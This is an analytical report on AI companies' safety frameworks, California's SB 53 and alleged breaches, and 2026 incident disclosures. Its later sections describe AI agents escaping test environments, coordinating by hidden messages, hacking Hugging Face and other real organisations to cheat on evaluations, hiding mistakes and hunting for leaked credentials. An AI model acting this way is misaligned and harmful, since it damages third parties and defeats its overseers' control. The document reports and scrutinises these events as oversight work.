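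Critics of policies like this one object that a commitment isn't real if the company that made it can rewrite it once it becomes restrictive. The timing partly supports this objection. On February 10, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it liked.

But that threshold's main requirement was fairly mild. Anthropic would have had to write a case identifying the most pressing risks from models with bad goals and explaining how it had reduced them. It had already published a report on much the same subject for Opus 4.6. So no pause was imminent, and the February dates are more consistent with Anthropic removing a commitment it expected to face than with it escaping a pause already due.

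Version 2.2 demanded more at the upper threshold, which covered models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Such a model needed, at a minimum, security designed to stop states from stealing its weights. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced it had reached the current version of this threshold less than nine months after dropping that requirement, in a November 10 amendment to its prospectus. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The current policy calls for the five projects once the threshold is reached, and lists security against states in the industry column.

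It's hard to say exactly what version 2.2 would have required in November, because the definitions differ and the old rule might not have applied until Anthropic had trained the next model. The rewrite still mattered, since it turned a condition for going ahead into a recommendation and the company reached the relevant point within the year.

Anthropic also argues that its early thresholds were badly specified. The record of the acceleration threshold bears this out.

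| Version | Date | When Anthropic counts the threshold as met |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A model can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", a combined measure of computing power and efficiency |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | As before, but "progress" means growth in AI's overall abilities, not in researchers' productivity |
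| 3.4 | July 2026 | Progress is, or should soon be, twice as fast as both the rate expected without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate seen without it, plausibly because of automation; or models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost |

Doubling the rate of progress requires more than doubling the yearly gain, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold combined gain. Doubling that rate means achieving two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

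The July change made the threshold harder to reach. If a shortage of chips halved the pace of progress while AI tools doubled it, the overall pace would stay the same despite AI's large contribution. Anthropic decided that this case would not count, because the threshold is meant to identify progress that feeds on itself and keeps speeding up. Anthropic admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

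The timing was again awkward, though, because Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, a week before the date on which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's models. The report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report, and most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Anthropic writes the definition of the threshold, and when an estimate is that close to it, a small change in the definition can determine whether the threshold has been crossed.

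Outsiders can't settle the question either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. To Anthropic's credit, it declared the threshold met in November, under the narrower definition, when it could probably have defended the opposite answer for a while longer.

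Anthropic had to change the thresholds because they were poorly defined, but it could have corrected the definitions without dropping its promise to stop. Version 3.0 also made the requirements for future models vaguer by replacing lists of required controls with a demand for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what a good argument looks like.

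### The cost of pausing alone

Anthropic's case therefore rests mainly on the argument about rivals. Anthropic reasons that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. In the same passage of version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a forecast.

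Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that in November Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. The company mainly wanted to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

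Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, and said it might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, which proved too pessimistic when the company delayed the release by at least six weeks.

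The delay is evidence that a careful company can sustain a short pause, but it is much weaker evidence about a long one. The old promise had no time limit, and security that can withstand a leading state might take years to build. One morning's share price is also a poor measure of what rivals will gain.

Anthropic delayed the model largely because it wanted better security for the weights, which is close to what the old policy, version 2.2, would have required. But no published standard determines when the company has done enough, so it would break no commitment if it resumed in January with weights that a state could steal.

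Amodei's plans for a waiting period follow the same logic. He wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. If the longer wait is about right for safety, the difference roughly measures how much caution the company is willing to give up when it can't be sure others will wait too.

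The argument also depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can pull others toward safer practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He grants that a company that is behind can still influence others to some extent, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses both concessions against him. If Anthropic could lead on safety from second place, the world would lose less from a pause than the company's argument implies. Mowshowitz also considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so in his view leading others toward them does little to make up for a faster race.

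I find no way to settle that disagreement from the policy's history, which contains no long pause by any leading company.

Amodei adds that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This promise to pause has no threshold, test or deadline. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2. Anthropic may publish more soon, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a plan for a policy framework on how fast AI development should go.

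### How other companies handle the same problem

Anthropic had also made governments a version of its old promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic and fifteen other companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The agreement makes no exception for competitors being less careful, so Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with it, although each company sets its own thresholds and nobody enforces the agreement.

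By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, and METR counted which elements each contained.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
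| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies kept the right to change their frameworks, so the critics' objection applies to all of them. Only eight had conditions for halting development. METR counted Anthropic among the eight based on version 2.2, which the company replaced two months later. METR also counted whether an element was present, not how firm it was. For example, it credited xAI with thresholds, though xAI describes them as part of what it "may utilize" to manage risk.

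Some companies' policies had taken rivals' conduct into account before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was less specific, stating that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

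Anthropic's earlier policy also had such a clause. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections and so endangered the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. This exception already covered the situation Anthropic feared, which weakens the company's account of version 3.0, where it describes the old policy as applying regardless of what other developers did. OpenAI's clause and the old footnote both start from a commitment and allow an exception once a rival has done something specific, whereas version 3.0 makes that commitment only in a few favorable situations.

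A December 2025 study graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify risks, analyze and evaluate them, treat them, and govern the process. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to determine afterwards whether it had complied. A company that combined the best practices already in use among its peers would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

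The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The weights also involve judgment, and the scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. Anthropic's 34% is for the policy before version 3.0. The new version might have scored higher on reporting and outside review but lower on the treatment of risks, where a firm condition for stopping had been one of the policy's strengths.

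## California's law on frontier AI and the alleged breaches

Until 2026, no AI statute required companies to follow their own safety frameworks. California changed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1 of that year. The law lets each large company decide what safety rules to adopt and makes it liable for breaking them. During the law's first year, critics accused OpenAI of breaching it with four model releases and questioned one release by Google. The state has sued OpenAI, but under older laws rather than SB 53.

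### From a vetoed bill to a disclosure law

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended much of what became the new law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), written the month Newsom signed the bill, describes it as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

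Legislators narrowed the bill further to satisfy opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the annual revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million, and made several kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm. Within a year, the lack of audits meant outsiders could not check what OpenAI had done, and the narrower reporting rules meant OpenAI did not have to report its most serious known incident.

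### What the law requires

SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10^26 computing operations, so a company can't avoid the law by splitting the work into stages. The law also covers developers that have only begun to train such a model. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including that of affiliates, have many more duties. Neither threshold measures danger, and the law might not apply if a company found a way to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power.

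| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Since January 1, 2026, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish a materially changed framework and justify the change | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add risk assessments | Before or at release |
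| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use of models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Alert a suitable authority to an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours |

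The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the protections it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. The law sets no minimum for what the company must do about any of them.

The framework covers only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines by cause as well as scale. To qualify, the harm must come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes gradual harm to users' mental health, however severe or widespread.

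A developer can publish the report on each new model as part of a system card. A large developer has to summarize in it the assessments it made under its framework, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and what else it did to follow the framework. These summaries let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its rules, and most of the allegations below began with such a comparison.

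SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also be truthful about whether they follow their frameworks. A large developer that skips a required test and then announces that it complied has therefore probably broken the law twice. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could excuse the announcement but not the skipped test, because it applies only to statements.

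### Who can report and who can sue

The law protects employees who report a breach or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities or someone in the company with power to act. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

But this protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and the committee's analysis records that contractors lost their protection. "Illusion" is too strong, because an older section of California's Labor Code already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law. An engineer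 outside the safety team who reveals a breach of the framework should therefore still have some protection. The gap is in reports of dangers that break no law, and it is quite wide because a company can do something dangerous that its framework never ruled out.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and only from large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, but the statute doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company failed to publish four required risk ratings for each of three models, a court might find three violations or twelve, so the maximum penalty would be $3 million or $12 million.

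### Liability for self-written rules

Suppose two companies each release a model without testing it for signs that it could escape human control. One had written that it would run this test on every new model and publish the results, so it has broken the law. The other had written only that it considers such risks "where appropriate", so it probably hasn't, although the public faces the same risk from both.

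There is a serious case for designing a law this way. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma: legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better rules later. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's plan for a stricter federal framework and found that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depended on methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. If a legislature had written a detailed test for loss of control into law in 2025, the test would very likely have been poor.

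Another advantage of the design is that two documents may be enough to show that a company promised a test and didn't do it, whereas proving that a model is unsafe is difficult. The alleged breaches show that even comparing the documents can lead to a dispute over wording.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company rated as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developers did not intend, and that OpenAI released the model without adequate safeguards.

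That month, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company said the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy.

The rule OpenAI describes is sensible enough, because a model that is good at hacking but loses track of what it is doing after an hour has fewer chances to cause a disaster on its own. The problem is that OpenAI explained its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model, so the public learned of it at the same time as the release it was meant to justify.

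The evidence that the model lacked autonomy is also thin. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher notes that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. If so, the model may have had such autonomy even though none was demonstrated. Gallagher also notes that OpenAI describes itself in the safety report's introduction as "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledges on page 29 that these may not appear to meet the framework's standard. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the framework was not ambiguous.

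The critics have the stronger argument on timing, though not necessarily on wording. If OpenAI thought its framework was unclear, SB 53 allowed it to add the autonomy condition openly, publish a justification and release the same model. The main drawback would have been admitting that it was changing a safety rule. OpenAI avoided that admission by calling the change a clarification, but it took on a legal risk, because a court could decide that the original wording meant what the Midas Project thought it meant.

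No court has ruled on the alleged breach. The Attorney General has not publicly brought a case over the release, and no other body is responsible for settling such a dispute before a model is released.

### Google's update of Gemini 3 Deep Think

On February 12, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with symbols, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

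The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations for the updated Deep Think. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that the results supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out one week after the Deep Think update, with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had run on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, and that for seven days the public used a frontier model whose published safety tests were for its predecessor.

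That inference is plausible but unproven. Extra reasoning time can raise a score considerably even when the underlying model stays the same. But Google's clause refers to performance, not new models, and performance on this test more than doubled. A puzzle benchmark is weak evidence of a model's ability to help make biological weapons, but Google could have limited the clause to dangerous capabilities.

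Google's second answer may well clear it of breaching its framework. If it did the additional evaluations, it kept its promise to evaluate, even though nobody outside the company saw the results. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. If Deep Think had changed that much, Google had to publish a summary as well as do the evaluations. SB 53 lets each company's framework describe when a modification is substantial, so Google has a large say in whether it owed the public a summary.

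The case against Google is weaker than the one against OpenAI because the main fact is disputed, and Google could settle that dispute by stating which model was running. The state has not announced any action against Google either.

### The missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra

In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. The framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also commits OpenAI to assigning the model a "risk tier" from one to three in each category. Each tier has its own protections.

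OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini found no risk tiers in any of their system cards. The Midas Project's September complaint alleged that each release broke SB 53.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" of its compliance. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its existing practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

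This defense works best for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, so readers had a clear warning even without a tier from one to three. A court might treat the missing tier as a labeling issue and impose a small fine, or none.

This argument is much less convincing for loss of control. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk. If so, OpenAI can't point to an equivalent rating under another name. OpenAI either didn't make the assessment, which would break its framework, or made it and left out the summary that the statute requires. It could perhaps argue that other material in the system cards amounted to an assessment, but would then have to explain why it didn't assign the tier.

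Describing the new framework as an explanation is also risky for OpenAI. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If the May document only explains how other policies fit the law, those policies contain the binding rules, and OpenAI's earlier dispute over the Preparedness Framework becomes more serious.

A breach is easier to show in this dispute than in the other two, because OpenAI said it would make specific entries and anyone can look for them.

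### Why the state sued under other laws

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls can count without any injury, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test the developer is running to provoke it. The Institute for Law & AI thought it "far from clear" that any of the California, New York and Illinois laws required disclosure of the breach.

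This is an odd result for a law meant to give the state early warning. When an attempt to contain a model fails, regulators could learn from it before anyone dies. OpenAI and outside investigators made the details public, though SB 53 did not require them to.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53, although the allegations sound like violations of SB 53. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI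 laboratory has found.

Bonta's choice probably reflects the remedies available under each law. SB 53's penalty section provides for capped fines. Under the other two laws, a judge can order a company to change how it tests its models, which is worth more to the state than a few million dollars. A nuisance claim also doesn't depend on what OpenAI wrote in its framework. The suit may still make frameworks more important, because a policy written for SB 53 can serve as evidence of what the company knew it should do.

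As of early December, the state had brought no publicly known case for breach of a framework. Nobody knows how a California court would read an ambiguous safety rule, or how much it would defer to the company that wrote the rule.

### The incentive to write vaguely

A company that faces penalties for breaking its own rules has a reason to write vague ones, because breaches of precise rules are easier to detect. In August 2025, before the law, xAI stated that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. If xAI had promised only to consider honesty before deployment, outsiders could not have used the score to show a breach.

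Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is the clearest evidence that a company responded to SB 53 by limiting its obligations. Anthropic published it shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher describes the framework as "significantly thinner" than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and says it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding protections to them. If Gallagher is right, a model could reach the highest tier without triggering any specific legal duty to protect the public from it.

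Gallagher treats Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause in February 2026 as part of the same pattern, but the connection is weak. According to Anthropic, SB 53 did not cover the policy that contained the promise, so the company had little reason to weaken that policy to avoid a fine. Anthropic cited competition as its reason for removing the promise.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, saying it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. But when a high test score would force a company to stop, staff may have a reason to find that the score isn't quite high enough. A regulator who demanded precise thresholds without checking the measurements might therefore get generous readings of the results.

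OpenAI's May framework is evidence that safety frameworks are not simply becoming vaguer. OpenAI wrote it after SB 53 took effect, and it is more specific than the law requires, with numbered tiers, protections for each tier and a category for loss of control that the Preparedness Framework lacked. This led to an accusation that OpenAI had broken the law three times, which may make other companies wary of making similarly detailed commitments.

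The European Union's code of practice probably explains that extra detail. OpenAI's four categories match the four risks that the code tells companies to assess, and the code also requires companies to define risk tiers. A company can hardly leave loss of control out of its framework if another regulator already tells it to assess that risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI each now keep a document for regulators alongside the policy they describe as guiding their work, though two documents aren't enough to establish a trend. Anthropic's regulatory document is weaker than its policy, while OpenAI's contains promises that the company may not have built into its release process. Readers can therefore no longer assume that the safety rules a company talks about most are the ones with legal force.

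The maximum fine is too small to explain much of this by itself. A lawyer would worry more about bad publicity and about suits like Bonta's, brought under other laws, in which a company's specific promises can be quoted against it. Those pressures existed before SB 53, but the law made the documents easier to find and harder to dismiss as aspirations.

Audits alone would not solve the problem. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework requires so little. Gallagher would prefer a system like financial accounting, where a private expert body writes the standards and a government agency oversees it. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards is a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best ones. The two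 positions are partly compatible, because Ball objects to officials writing technical rules, and in accounting neither officials nor the regulated companies write them. No comparable standards body yet exists for frontier AI, and the Carnegie analysis lists how detailed frameworks should be among the questions California still has to answer.

### New York, Europe and Washington

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Unlike California, New York will also have a specialized office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. That office could matter more than New York's higher fines, because it can question a company about a framework that lacks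 detail before anything goes wrong.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a company can sign the EU's code of practice to show that it does so. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

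| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary; the duties behind it have applied since August 2025, and the power to fine since August 2026 |
| Who chooses the risks to assess? | The company, within the law's definition of catastrophic risk | The company, within a similar definition | The code names four, and the company must look for others |
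| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU code still lets companies set their own thresholds, so they still have an incentive to write vaguely, though the code gives them less scope to do so. The fine could also be much larger than California's. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion. The code also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is hurt, which seems to fit an event like the Hugging Face hack better than California's definition does.

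The federal government has tried to override state AI laws but has not yet succeeded. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 took effect anyway. On March 20, 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace the state laws.

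A bipartisan draft in Congress called the Great American AI Act would make developers of leading models disclose risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. In mid-November, a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as the state's, so that companies need not report incidents twice.

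California is meanwhile reconsidering SB 53. When OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen the law, Fortune (2026) reported a concern that large companies could afford stricter security more easily than their competitors. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Such costs are a reason to keep a revenue threshold, but a weak reason to let the largest developers write their own rules as loosely as they like.

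On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that analyzed SB 53, introduced AB 1 to build on that law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorsed AB 1, subject to technical fixes, and backed SB 27, a far more aggressive bill introduced the same day. SB 27 would require companies to spend a minimum amount on safety and security, limit the share of computing power they use for AI research, and make them wait before using a new model in that research. The government, rather than each company, would decide how some of those limits change over time.

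## Incident reports by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack even though California did not require it to. OpenAI and Anthropic then both published accounts of more incidents. The dates in these accounts show how long each company took to notice a problem, tell the people affected and inform the public. The dates are more useful than the number of incidents, because a company that searches harder will find more.

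### The Hugging Face incident by date

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test.

Most of the dates below come from the blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, which OpenAI published together on August 26. Hugging Face, the victim, gave its first account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

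| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Models in training reach the internet without permission and leave messages for one another | An internal team at OpenAI, which sees some of this |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to a hacking test whose models are passing messages | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI finds that models have taken control of an internal software service, rebuilds it and resumes testing | OpenAI's security team; JFrog, the software's developer, hears of the flaw on July 6 |
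| July 11–13 | Models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion but doesn't know whose models are responsible |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack, having told law enforcement | The public, but nobody has linked it to OpenAI |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI still doesn't suspect its own models |
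| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and the two companies match their findings | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full report, and outside investigators publish theirs | The public |

OpenAI's technical report describes the June 27 alert and the advice to let the test continue. Neither appears in the report's table of key events or in the 16-event timeline in the blog post, which more people will read. The blog post says the leaders handling the July 5 incident were unaware of the messages between models. That may well be true, but on-call responders had identified those messages eight days earlier, and OpenAI failed to get the information to the leaders who needed it.

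OpenAI was also franker in the blog post, where it conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", than in the technical report, where it wrote only that they "could have".

The first announcement, by OpenAI (2026) on July 21, mentioned none of these early signs. It credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally, although Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its own systems. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI had given no date for releasing them. When Hugging Face published a 23-page account at the end of July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post, according to Fortune (2026).

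### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent research group, work on its premises for six days over three visits. METR's 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is more than twice as long as OpenAI's. The investigators found that about 1,200 AI agents, each meant to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

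The investigators had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, mostly about how the models behaved. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. It also limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which left out the warning signs of late May. The June 27 alert fell within those dates, but none of the seven questions covered how OpenAI handled it. As a result, no outside investigator has published an explanation of why OpenAI's staff let the test continue. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike check key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

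The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and they worked from data that OpenAI selected. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis contained deliberate falsehoods.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the redactions the report notes. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the work. It also discloses that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions. This is a good argument for having some investigators whom companies can't turn away.

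Still, the review was substantive. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, up from about 285.

### Anthropic's search and its correction

OpenAI's July 21 announcement prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own hacking tests for similar behavior two days later. Anthropic published the results a week after that in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organizations. The earliest dated from April. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

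Anthropic described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In their written reasoning, the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

In a later assessment, Anthropic largely withdrew this explanation. It said that the models had plenty of evidence that the systems were real, but interpreted it in ways that let them continue. Researchers reran parts of the most worrying incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with stronger hints that the setting was real. The model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed, and blamed its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

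Anthropic had also missed a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had skipped a set of test runs that turned out to have internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR.

### OpenAI's deadlines and the autumn reports

In September, the press revealed that OpenAI had not disclosed an incident involving a wiki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company replied that it had considered the case similar to others it had already shared. It said the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such behavior, and it promised a framework.

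OpenAI announced its framework on September 16, together with six more incidents, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, reported. In these cases, models had hidden mistakes, looked for leaked credentials and uploaded files to public websites, among other things. The framework lets any employee flag a suspected incident, which the safety and alignment teams then place on one of three tracks:

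- cases ready for disclosure, which OpenAI will publish within six business days;
- cases needing a minor investigation, which it will publish within 12 business days;
- cases needing a larger investigation, which have no fixed deadline.

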